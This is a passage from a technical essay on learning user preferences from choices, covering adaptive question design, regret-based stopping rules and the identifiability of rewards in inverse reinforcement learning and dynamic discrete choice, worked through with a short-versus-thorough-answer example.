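To apply the third assumption, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate perfectly rational agents, then let it adapt. Without that initial training, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless as estimates of what the agents wanted, but it predicted their behaviour better. For perfectly rational agents on new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% with the initial training.

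The experiment largely supports the reply, at least for simulated agents that used the same planner throughout. A rough assumption of rationality was enough to avoid the worst errors. But that assumption came from the researchers and not from the behaviour, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's main point. It also doesn't resolve subtler cases, such as distinguishing a user who loves brevity from one who wrongly believes that short answers are more reliable, because both are close to rational. This ambiguity affects even single choices, and inferring rewards from sequences of actions adds others, such as unknown discounting and reward shaping.

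### What other people's choices can resolve

Data from many people help when a confound leaves a pattern too faint to see in one person. With the two populations in the habit example, three choices from each of about 200 users would be enough to show that order matters. If a sample of users answered the same questions on several days, a developer could estimate how much tastes usually vary from day to day and have the assistant put less weight on ten choices from a single sitting. In both cases, the population model has to include the confound, or the developer will mistake the repetition for lasting tastes.

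Data from more people doesn't help separate strength of taste from carefulness, or wants from planning, because each person's choices are ambiguous in the same way. It only makes the estimates of the combined quantities more precise.

Pooling can also hide an error that most people share. Suppose users' brevity coefficients would average 0.5 if they judged accuracy correctly, but a widespread belief that longer answers are more accurate lowers the average to 0.2. A new user who doesn't share the belief has a coefficient of 0.5. If the assistant gives this user's ten choices a weight of 17%, as in the earlier example, its estimate will average about 0.25, and it will write this user longer answers because of other people's mistake. Revelt and Train's averaging check wouldn't detect this, since the population model predicts everyone's choices correctly. A developer could detect it by showing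 verified accuracy ratings to a random sample of users and measuring how much their average coefficient changes.

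## Which questions should be asked, and when is the answer good enough to act on?

So far, the assistant has mostly learned from whatever pairs of answers the user happened to see. If it can choose the pairs, it can learn much more from a few choices. It also has to decide when to stop asking, which depends on what it will do with the estimate.

### Where a choice reveals most

Suppose first that brevity is the only unknown taste. For answers that differ by $x$ hundred words, a choice carries information $x^2p(1-p)$, which falls once the choice becomes too predictable. To find the best difference, let $z = \beta x$ and write the information as

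$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\,z^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z(2p-1) = 2$, which holds when $|z|$ is about 2.4. The user then picks the answer they prefer about 92% of the time. Such a lopsided choice is informative because the rare picks of the other answer show how strong the taste is relative to the noise. For a user with a coefficient of 0.5, the answers in the best pair differ by 480 words. One choice between them is as informative as seven or eight choices between answers that differ by 100 words.

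Now suppose the assistant is estimating $r$, the number of points of coverage the user would give up to save 100 words. If the short answer saves $b$ hundred words and loses $c$ points, the utility difference is $\Delta = \beta^C(rb - c)$. When $\beta^C$ is known, the information about $r$ is $(\beta^C b)^2\,p(1-p)$. For a given $b$, this is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the user is indifferent. With $r = 1.67$ and 300 words saved, the most informative pair is one where the short answer loses five points. A pair where it loses no points gives 40% less information about $r$.

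Both results depend on the user's tastes. If the coefficient on brevity were 1 instead of 0.5, the 480-word difference would provide less than half the information of a 240-word difference. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) makes the general point that the most precise design depends on the part-worths it is meant to estimate. The assistant therefore needs a provisional estimate of those tastes before it asks anything, and it can get one from the population distribution.

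### One cycle of adaptive questioning

An adaptive method updates the individual posterior after each answer and uses it to choose the next question. Suppose the coverage coefficient is 0.3 and the brevity coefficient is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. One cycle goes as follows:

1. **Predict the answers.** For each candidate pair, calculate the chance of a short pick at each possible coefficient. If the short answer saves 300 words and loses five points, these chances are 29%, 50% and 71%.
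2. **Calculate the expected information gain.** Let $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measure uncertainty about an answer in bits. If coefficient $k$ has probability $\pi_k$ and gives a short pick with probability $p_k$, the gain is $H(\sum_k \pi_k p_k) - \sum_k \pi_k H(p_k)$. The second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew the user's tastes.
3. **Ask the question with the largest gain.**
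4. **Update the posterior** with the user's answer.

| Candidate pair | Chance of a short pick | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 300 words, loses no points | 80% | 0.043 bits |
| Saves 300 words, loses five points | 50% | 0.066 bits |
| Saves 100 words, loses two points | 48% | 0.008 bits |

The assistant asks about the second pair. The user's choice in the third pair is almost as uncertain, but mostly because of noise. If the user picks the thorough answer, the probabilities become 36%, 50% and 14%.

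In the next cycle, the same pair has an expected gain of 0.061 bits, compared with 0.060 for a version that loses four points. Adapting to the first answer therefore makes almost no difference here. It matters more when people differ widely and their answers are accurate enough to show which kind of person is answering.

### Polyhedral questions

Polyhedral methods choose each question to split the set of weights that still fit the person's answers. The error-free user's first two picks put the weight on brevity between 0.50 and 0.75, with the two weights summing to one, so the next question should split this range at its midpoint, 0.625. A user with that weight would give up 1.67 points to save 100 words, so the question again trades 300 words for five points. With more attributes, the method of Toubia, Hauser and Simester cuts the remaining region through its centre, at right angles to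 its longest axis, because the person's tastes are least certain along that axis.

One mistaken answer can rule out the true coefficients, and later questions can't recover them. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, addressed this by giving every answer some chance of being wrong and by adding prior information about the population. They simulated people answering eight questions with four options each, then estimated each person's part-worths by hierarchical Bayes. The table shows the typical error in these estimates.

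| Question design | Noisy answers, varied tastes | Noisy answers, similar tastes | Accurate answers, varied tastes | Accurate answers, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.645 | 0.583 | 0.489 |
| Fixed, attributes varied independently | 0.644 | 0.604 | 0.562 | 0.450 |
| Designed for the average person | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.514 | 0.404 |
| Polyhedral | 0.599 | 0.630 | 0.497 | 0.441 |
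| Polyhedral, with errors and a prior | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.392 |

In the best case, the improved method had 23% less error than random questions. In the 2004 simulations, going from eight questions to 16 made estimates about 25% more accurate, so as a rough comparison, good questions could help almost as much as doubling the survey's length. But most of this gain doesn't require adapting the questions to each person. Compared with questions designed for the average person, the improved method reduced error by 13% when answers were accurate and tastes varied, and by 4% or less in the other three cases. The simulations also gave both methods accurate information about the population, which a developer would have to estimate.

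In the 2004 simulations, the original polyhedral method did worse than random questions when answers were noisy and tastes varied (0.928 against 0.892).

### Robots and language models that choose questions

Robotics researchers use similar methods to learn how people want a robot to move. People can find it difficult to demonstrate the motion they want or give it a numerical score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore ask them to compare two trajectories. Their method, volume removal, picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the possible reward functions. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

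Volume removal can score an uninformative question as highly as an informative one. In the brevity example, if $P$ is the overall chance that the person picks the short answer, the expected amount removed, before rescaling, is $2P(1-P)$. This is 0.500 for the second pair in the earlier table and 0.499 for the third, although the second pair gives eight times as much information. Two identical answers would also score 0.5. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, reports that volume removal often presents people with very similar trajectories. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends information gain instead, because it accounts for whether the person can answer confidently. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is generally intractable, so these methods usually choose one question at a time.

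Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, applied information gain to an AI assistant. Their system first learns how preferences about answers are correlated across a population. It then asks a new user about a few of them, such as conversational tone, and infers the rest. In tests with simulated users, a score of 0% meant an answer written without preference information, and 100% meant one written with the user's full preferences. Assuming the user had average preferences scored 75.5% with no questions, and asking five questions raised the score to 80.8%.

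Five adaptively chosen questions did only as well as six random ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between preferences, further questions improved little on the population average. They also report that their method needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask them. But in three of the four subject areas, that model scored worse than assuming average tastes, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the training was weak than that adaptive questions are valuable.

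*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to word the questions and a statistical model to choose among them, then recommends one of 75 investment portfolios. In simulations with five kinds of investor, the average utility lost by not recommending the best portfolio was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems lost 0.678 and 0.651 after one question. A version of GUIDE limited to pairwise comparisons lost 0.279, so the early lead came from survey data about investors and from identifying relevant attributes, not from the variety of questions.

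In *BED-LLM* (2025), choosing questions by Bayesian experimental design led to better film recommendations for 200 simulated users than letting a language model choose the questions unaided. The advantage was clearest when the model simulating the user was of a different class from the one asking the questions. Real users also differ from the questioning model, but they give inconsistent answers, which most of these simulations don't reproduce.

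### What richer answers add

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. A ranking of three has six possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 2.6 bits. Under the logit model, a ranking is equivalent to picking the best of the three and then the better of the other two, so the assistant observes two choices while the user reads only one extra answer. *APReL* notes that letting people answer "about equal" can speed up learning.

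Ratings help most when a choice would be predictable. If a user could report their noisy utility difference exactly, each report would carry $x^2/3$ of information about $\beta$. A choice carries at most $x^2/4$, when the user is indifferent, so a rating adds little near that point. When the user picks one answer 92% of the time, the choice carries only $0.076x^2$, and the rating is more than four times as informative. Real ratings are less informative than this because people use rating scales differently.

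The system can also ask which attribute decided a user's choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added such questions to comparisons and learned simulated people's reward functions much faster, especially when those people fully knew their own reward functions. Real people may not. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also found that people's general priorities can be a poor guide to how they choose on length, so asking about a specific pair is probably safer than asking about general priorities.

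Response times could help measure strong preferences. In a standard model of decisions, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the average decision time is proportional to $\tanh(\Delta/2)/(\Delta/2)$. Doubling $\Delta$ from 2.4 to 4.8 raises the choice probability only from 92% to 99%, but it cuts the decision time by about 40%. The assistant would have to separate decision time from distractions and from reading time, which is longer for long answers.

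### When uncertainty is harmless

Regret is the utility a user loses because the assistant didn't take the best action for them. Suppose the assistant must give either the short answer or the thorough one, and its posterior for the utility difference $\Delta$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. It gives the short answer if $\mu$ is positive. The expected regret is

$$R = \tau\,\phi(\mu/\tau) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\tau),$$

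where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Regret depends on how far $\mu$ is from zero as well as on how wide the posterior is.

In the original pair, the short answer saves 300 words and loses three points. With a coverage coefficient of 0.3, it is better for anyone whose brevity coefficient is above 0.3. Compare two users:

- The first has a posterior mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The assistant knows little about how strongly this user likes brevity, but almost every plausible coefficient favours the short answer. Expected regret is 0.0003.
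- The second has a posterior mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.06. This posterior is five times narrower, but 5% of it lies below 0.3. Expected regret is 0.0036, about ten times as high.

Both amounts are negligible when a mistake does little harm. But suppose the points missing from the short answer include a warning about a medicine. Users with coefficients above 0.3 already know about it, but the others would lose 20 units of utility by missing it. For the second user, the short answer has an expected benefit of 0.30 and an expected loss of $0.048 \times 20 = 0.96$. The assistant should give the thorough answer, even though there is a 95% chance that the short one would be better. It should give the short answer only if the probability of that loss is below about 1.5%.

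### Whether to ask, act or defer

Perfect knowledge of a user's tastes would at best eliminate the expected regret, so no number of questions can be worth more than that. If $R$ is the expected regret now, $E[R']$ is its expected value after one more answer, and the estimate will guide $n$ similar decisions, the question is worth its cost $c$ when

$$n\,(R - E[R']) > c.$$

An informative question can have no value under this rule. With the three possible brevity coefficients from the adaptive cycle and the original pair of answers, the short answer is better on average, with an expected regret of 0.075. The question with the largest information gain wouldn't change that decision, whichever answer the user picked. But the decision would change if the user picked the thorough answer five times in a row, so a rule that looks only one question ahead can stop too early.

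The same question helps when the assistant must choose between answers that differ by 300 words and five points. Neither answer is better on average, and the expected regret is 0.225. The user's choice reduces it to 0.130, a reduction of 0.095 per decision. But the user has to read an extra answer to make the comparison. If that adds 200 words, with a penalty of 0.5 per hundred, the total penalty is 1, so the question is worthwhile only if it will guide at least 11 similar decisions.

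Tiwari and colleagues use a practical version of this idea. Their system scores each question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the ranking of portfolios, and stops asking when the ranking settles. It can therefore ignore details of a person's tastes that wouldn't affect the recommendation.

The assistant can also let the user decide. If the user can recognize the better option, this is worthwhile when asking lowers the user's utility by less than the expected regret of the assistant's best action. In the medicine example, that action has an expected regret of 0.30. A ten-word offer to include the warnings lowers the user's utility by about 0.04, so the assistant should make the offer. But this works only if users who need the warnings know that they need them.

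Deferring to the user can be worthwhile even when the assistant knows the user's coefficients exactly. Suppose the short answer is better by $\Delta = 0.6$ on average. If the random remainders reflect real needs of the moment, such as being in a hurry, letting the user choose raises expected utility by $\ln(1+e^{-\Delta}) = 0.44$, before subtracting the effort of choosing. If the remainders are mistakes, the user picks the worse answer 35% of the time and loses 0.21 on average. The assistant can't tell from choice data alone which case applies, so the decision to defer also depends on what it assumes about the remainders.

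### Judging insurance choices from fewer answers

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2021) used estimates of individual tastes to judge whether people made good decisions. Each of 111 people made 80 choices between lotteries and 24 decisions about whether to buy insurance. Gao and colleagues used the lottery choices to estimate each person's attitude to risk, including how they weighed probabilities, and then calculated how much money each insurance decision was worth to that person, compared with the alternative.

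Even with 80 choices per person, maximum likelihood failed to estimate the most general model for 31 of the 111 people. A hierarchical Bayes model produced estimates for everyone, and they were less extreme. For nine of the 80 people with both estimates, one method had the utility of money curving upward and the other had it curving downward, which can change how their insurance decisions are judged.

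Gao and colleagues also re-estimated the hierarchical model using a random subset of each person's lottery choices. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible benefit that a person's insurance decisions achieved. The table shows how closely each person's efficiency estimated from the subset matched the estimate from all 80 choices.

| Lottery choices per person | Correlation with the 80-choice estimate |
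|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.97 |

With 40 choices, the correlation for one of the probability-weighting parameters was only 0.68. Different combinations of parameters can imply similar attitudes to a particular risk, so the verdict on a person's decisions was more stable than the description of their tastes. But these correlations don't measure accuracy. The smaller samples were part of the same 80 choices, so an estimate from 20 choices could match the full model even if both misrepresented the person.

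In the most direct test of acting on the estimates, Gao and colleagues calculate that a rule that stopped offering insurance to people whose first 12 decisions had a negative total value would have raised total welfare by 108%. The probability of harm alone would have been a poor guide. After 12 periods, each of one person's decisions was about as likely to be harmful as not, but the gains were larger than the losses, so the total kept rising.

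The calculation uses the same estimated tastes to choose whom to exclude and to measure the benefit. When someone's insurance purchases conflict with their lottery choices, it treats the purchases as mistakes. If that person bought insurance for peace of mind, which the lotteries didn't measure, withdrawing the insurance could make them worse off even though the calculation showed an improvement.

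## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover when demonstrators differ?

People often choose with later consequences in mind, which most of the models so far leave out. A user who picks a thorough answer may enjoy detail, or may dislike reading and want to avoid coming back with the same problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a reward function from sequences of actions. It often assumes that the people who act, called demonstrators or experts, all want the same thing.

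Suppose a short answer never solves the user's problem, so their next message is about the same problem, while a thorough answer always solves it. Ana gets a reward of 1 from a short answer and 0 from a thorough one, but loses 2 whenever she returns with an old problem. Rewards and losses one message later count 0.8 times as much as those now. A short answer therefore gains Ana 1 now and loses her $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ later. This makes it worth 0.6 less to her than a thorough answer, so by the logit formula she picks the short answer 35% of the time.

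Ben doesn't mind returning, but dislikes short answers by 0.6. Like Ana, he picks them 35% of the time, so a logit model of single choices would give both users a coefficient of −0.6 for short answers. If an update made short answers solve problems too, Ana would pick them 73% of the time, while Ben would stay at 35%. The assistant would then need to distinguish Ana from Ben to serve both well.

### One model from two fields

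Economists call their models of people who plan ahead dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the most common versions of these models and of IRL have the same mathematical form. Both describe a person who is in some state $s$ (here, with a new or an old problem) and takes an action $a$, which leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.8 in the example, measures how much the person cares about later rewards. With the scale of the noise set to 1, the value of an action is

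$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

and the person chooses with the probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The first line is the soft Bellman equation, and the second is the logit formula with $Q$ in place of utility, which machine learning researchers call the softmax policy. For Ana, $V$ is 2.19 with a new problem and 0.19 with an old one. With a new problem, a short answer has $Q = 1 + 0.8 \times 0.19 = 1.15$ and a thorough one has $Q = 0.8 \times 2.19 = 1.75$, which gives the difference of −0.6.

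In the econometric model, Ana always picks the best option, and her choices look random because the analyst can't see everything that matters to her at that moment. The logarithm in $V$ is the expected utility of the best option when the unseen remainders follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero. In maximum-entropy IRL, her choices are random because she gets a bonus for varying her actions, equal to the entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, and there are no unseen remainders.

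In Ana's case, picking the short answer with probability $p$ changes her expected value by $-0.6p$ and adds an entropy bonus. The total peaks at 0.44 when $p = 0.35$, where the bonus is 0.65. In the econometric model, 0.65 is the average remainder of the answer she picks, because she picks short answers mostly when she has an unseen reason to want one. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models imply the same $Q$, policy and distribution of observed sequences, so no amount of such data can show which explanation is right.

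The explanation for randomness in the user's behaviour matters when the assistant decides whether to defer to the user, as it did for single choices. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Bayesian IRL, an older method, treats the randomness as error instead.

Economists and IRL researchers also use the reward function for different purposes. Economists mostly use it to predict how people would respond to a change that hasn't happened yet. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners that predicts the effects of cutting the country's very high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for anyone to estimate those effects directly. IRL researchers mostly want a machine to behave as the demonstrators do. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million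 parameters to 110 million trips, and the quality of its recommended routes rose by 16–24% on an overall measure.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine the reward

Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Choices therefore reveal differences in $Q$, but each $Q$ mixes the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that produces a given policy. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

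$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy $\pi$, and no other rewards do. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards but only $n(k-1)$ free probabilities, which leaves one unknown for each state. The example has four rewards and two free probabilities. Setting $v$ to Ana's $V$ gives her rewards, and setting it to 2.19 in both states gives Ben's. Setting it to zero gives a reward of $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, so an analyst can always fit the data perfectly by taking the logarithm of each choice probability.

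| Situation and answer | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Log of choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problem, short | 1 | −0.6 | −1.04 |
| New problem, thorough | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Old problem, short | −1 | −0.6 | −1.04 |
| Old problem, thorough | −2 | 0 | −0.44 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant, which never affects behaviour. Ana's and Ben's rewards differ by more than a constant. Ana's reward becomes Ben's if we subtract 1.6 whenever she picks a short answer and add 2 when she later returns with the old problem. After discounting, these two changes cancel, so her best course of action stays the same.

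This change is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It adds $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $h$ is any function of the state. Along a sequence of states, the additions sum to

$$\big(\gamma h(s_1) - h(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma h(s_2) - h(s_1)\big) + \dots = -h(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the person started, so it is the same however they act. This ambiguity remains even if the analyst knows exactly how the person plans, unlike the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

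Assuming that rewards are weighted sums of attributes may not help. Under this assumption, maximum-entropy IRL estimates the coefficients by finding the highest-entropy policy that matches the demonstrators' average discounted attributes, which Rawat and Rust explain is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The fitting procedure adjusts the coefficients until simulated sessions contain as many short answers and as many returns as real ones. But in the example, every short answer produces exactly one return a message later, so a policy that matches the number of short answers also matches the number of returns. The data therefore fix only one combination of the two coefficients, $b - 0.8c = -0.6$, where $b$ is the reward for brevity and $c$ is the cost of returning. Ana's coefficients ($b=1$, $c=2$) and Ben's ($b=-0.6$, $c=0$) both satisfy this equation.

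### When the wrong reward is good enough

The assistant can still answer some questions correctly. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the choice probabilities gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

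For example, suppose the assistant must always give Ana short answers or always give her thorough ones, starting with a new problem. Always giving thorough answers is worth 0 to her. Always giving short ones brings 1 the first time and −1 every time after that, for a total of $1 - 0.8/0.2 = -3$. If the assistant uses the last column of the table, it calculates −2.19 for thorough answers and −5.19 for short ones. Both numbers are wrong, but short answers still come out 3 lower, so the assistant correctly chooses thorough answers.

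After the update, always giving short answers is worth $1/0.2 = 5$ to Ana. Its log-probability reward is still 3 lower than that of always giving thorough ones, so an assistant that relied on this reward would keep giving her thorough answers she no longer wants. It would also predict that she picks short answers 35% of the time, when the true rate is 73%. The reward still predicts correctly if the developer only removes one of several options, because the consequences of the remaining options don't change.

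### Fixing one reward in advance

Econometricians usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, and later Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, developed this approach. Kang sets out how it works, and the steps are easy to follow in the example. Suppose the analyst assumes that a thorough answer always has a reward of zero:

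1. The choice probabilities give a difference in $Q$ of −0.6 between short and thorough answers, in both states.
2. Thorough answers always lead to a new problem, so $V(s) = 0.8\,V(\text{new}) - \ln 0.646$. The only solution is $V = 2.19$ in both states.
3. The $Q$ of a short answer is $V + \ln 0.354 = 1.15$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state, $0.8 \times 2.19 = 1.75$, leaves a reward of −0.6.

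The analyst has recovered Ben's rewards, even if the data came from Ana. The assumed anchor is wrong for Ana, because her reward for a thorough answer is −2 when she has returned with an old problem. Using −2 as the anchor would recover her rewards exactly.

Kang describes an anchor action as a normalization, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an anchor doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit, which is also why an analyst can't detect a bad anchor from the data. But Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for an assistant that will change over time, because the anchor determines what the model predicts after an update. Outside information can make an anchor more credible. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it's enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, which an analyst could estimate from a separate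 dataset that records rewards.

The anchor has to be right for each person in a population of users. Suppose the analyst uses closing the chat as the anchor and sets its reward to zero for everyone. A user with a helpful colleague loses less by closing the chat than a user with nobody else to ask, so the fitted rewards will make the first user's early exits look like a dislike of the assistant's answers.

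### Learning from a second environment

Instead of assuming a reward, the analyst can watch the same rewards at work in two settings. Suppose that, before the full update, the developer releases a version in which short answers solve the problem half the time. For Ana, a short answer now has a net value of $1 - 0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.2$, and she picks it 55% of the time. Together with her earlier choices, this gives two equations,

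$$b - 0.8c = -0.6, \qquad b - 0.4c = 0.2,$$

and the only solution is $b = 1$ and $c = 2$. Ben would still pick short answers 35% of the time, which gives $b=-0.6$ and $c = 0$.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two people share a reward function but their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. This condition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can check. For each action, they place the matrices $I - \gamma_1 P_1$ and $I - \gamma_2 P_2$ side by side, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ contain that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack these pairs into one matrix. The policies identify the reward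 up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. In the assistant example the rank is three, as required.

The condition held for all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a 100-square grid when only the randomness of movement or only the discount factor changed. But it cannot hold if part of the state evolves independently of what the person does. For example, whether a user has a busy day might not depend on the answers they pick. Adding 5 to every reward on busy days would then leave all choices the same in any environment, so we can't tell from the choices whether the user enjoys busy days.

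An assistant doesn't need to resolve ambiguity about parts of the reward that depend only on things it can't influence, such as how busy the user is. Rolland and colleagues ask when data from some environments are enough to predict behaviour in a new one, even if the reward remains ambiguous. In a simulated investment problem with 400 states, they observed firms facing two levels of economic volatility. The matrix used to test whether the reward could be identified had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but every reward that fitted the data gave the right behaviour in a third environment with much higher volatility. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could also recover the weights exactly. This strong assumption about the form of the reward made up for the lack of more varied data, as assuming linear utility does in single choices.

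These results assume that the analyst knows each policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can grow large if the two environments are too alike. If Ana makes ten choices with each version of the assistant, the standard errors are about 1.4 for her reward from brevity and 2.3 for her penalty for returning, both larger than the true values. She would have to make about 53 choices with each version to reduce the standard error for the penalty to half the penalty's true value.

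### What if the demonstrators want different things?

The theorems also assume that the two people have the same reward function, which is the very thing in question when people differ. Suppose Dan, like Ana, gets 1 from a short answer, but he loses only 1 by returning and has a discount factor of 0.5. With the original assistant, a short answer has a net value to him of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so he picks it 62% of the time. An analyst who knows both discount factors but assumes shared rewards would solve

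$$b - 0.8c = -0.6, \qquad b - 0.5c = 0.5,$$

and get $b = 2.33$ and $c = 3.67$. These rewards fit both users' choices perfectly but belong to neither of them. After the full update, the model would predict that both pick short answers 91% of the time, when the true figure for both is 73%. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no shared reward fits, which would at least expose the mistake. Here one does fit, so the analyst gets no warning.

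An analyst can avoid the assumption by watching a single expert whose environment changes over time, as Rolland and colleagues suggest. The expert's rewards must stay the same, and the expert must notice the change. If Ana doesn't realize that short answers have improved, she will keep picking them 35% of the time, and the analyst will mistake her for Ben.

A developer could also randomly assign each user to one of two versions of the assistant. The two groups would then have the same distribution of rewards, even if no two people had the same rewards. If the net value of a short answer averages −0.6 in the group with the original version and 0.2 in the group with the half-improved one, the population averages of $b$ and $c$ must be 1 and 2. To estimate how much tastes vary, the developer needs a third version, because the variance of the net value depends on three unknowns: the variance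 of $b$, the variance of $c$ and their covariance. Each user also has to make several choices so the developer can separate lasting differences between users from noise.

None of this identifies $b$ and $c$ for a user who has seen only one version, so the population distribution has to supply the missing information. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed across users, with means of 0.5 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5. Even after unlimited choices with the original assistant, Ana's posterior means would be 0.32 for $b$ and 1.15 for $c$, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.39. The assistant would therefore predict that she picks short answers 58% of the time after the full update, when the true rate is 73%.

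### Methods that let rewards differ

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applies the hierarchical approach to sequences of actions. Each demonstration has its own reward function, drawn from a shared distribution that the method estimates from all the demonstrations. These can come from one person doing different tasks or from several people with different preferences. In one of the paper's models, each demonstration also has its own noise level. That would normally leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, so the model requires the rewards to be positive and to sum to one across states.

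They tested this model on simulated demonstrators in randomly generated environments, with one 50-step demonstration per reward function. They scored each method by how much reward its policies lost compared with the best possible policies. With 20 reward functions, the hierarchical model did better than a model that assumed one shared reward, and its policies outperformed the noisy demonstrators. As the number of demonstrations grew, the hierarchical model improved, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse because it averaged over more and more goals.

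The simulation therefore supports pooling when people differ, but the conditions were favourable because the true rewards came from the same family of distributions that the model assumed. The score also measured how well the policies performed, not how close the estimated rewards were to the true ones. A method that assigned Ben's rewards to Ana could still get a perfect score, because the best policy for both is always to pick thorough answers.

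In 2011, Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues proposed another approach, which sorts demonstrations into a few clusters, each with its own reward function. Their algorithm starts from a chosen number of clusters and alternates between estimating the probability that each demonstration belongs to each cluster and refitting each cluster's reward function using those probabilities as weights. It pools data within clusters, so a person can contribute as little as one demonstration. But it can separate people only by their behaviour, so with the original assistant it would put Ana and Ben in the same cluster, however many choices they made.

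Meta-learning pools data less explicitly. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kelvin Xu and colleagues use demonstrations of many tasks to find good starting values for a neural network's parameters. A few training steps on a handful of new demonstrations then adapt the network to a new task. In simulated navigation, this recovered useful rewards from images with far fewer demonstrations than training from scratch required. The starting values act like the population mean, and stopping after a few steps has an effect similar to shrinkage. But the method gives a single reward function for the new task, without measuring its uncertainty. The demonstrations also came from different tasks, which may vary quite differently from people's tastes.

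Econometricians more often assume that the population contains a few types of people. Suppose there are two types that pick short answers at different constant rates. The three unknowns are the two rates and the share of people in the first type. The shares of people who pick the short answer on their first choice, on their first two and on all three give three equations, so three choices per person can be enough. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu proved more general results in 2009. In a simple case where all types face the same transition probabilities, three periods per person are enough if the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. If past choices also affect current ones, as with habits, six periods can be enough.

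These results identify how common each type is and how it behaves, but the analyst still needs an anchor action or a second environment to find out what each type wants. Suppose half of users are like Ana and half are like Ben. After the full update, three short picks in a row raise the probability that a user is like Ana from 50% to 90%, whereas before the update a thousand picks would leave it at 50%.

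In 2011, Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller introduced a much faster way to estimate such models. Their method alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type, given that person's choices, and updating each type's choice probabilities and rewards. It uses the estimated choice probabilities to calculate the value of future states, instead of solving the full planning problem for every trial value of the rewards. It also allows a person's type to change over time. In simulations, the estimates were precise and took much less computing time than full solutions.

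### How the two traditions check their answers

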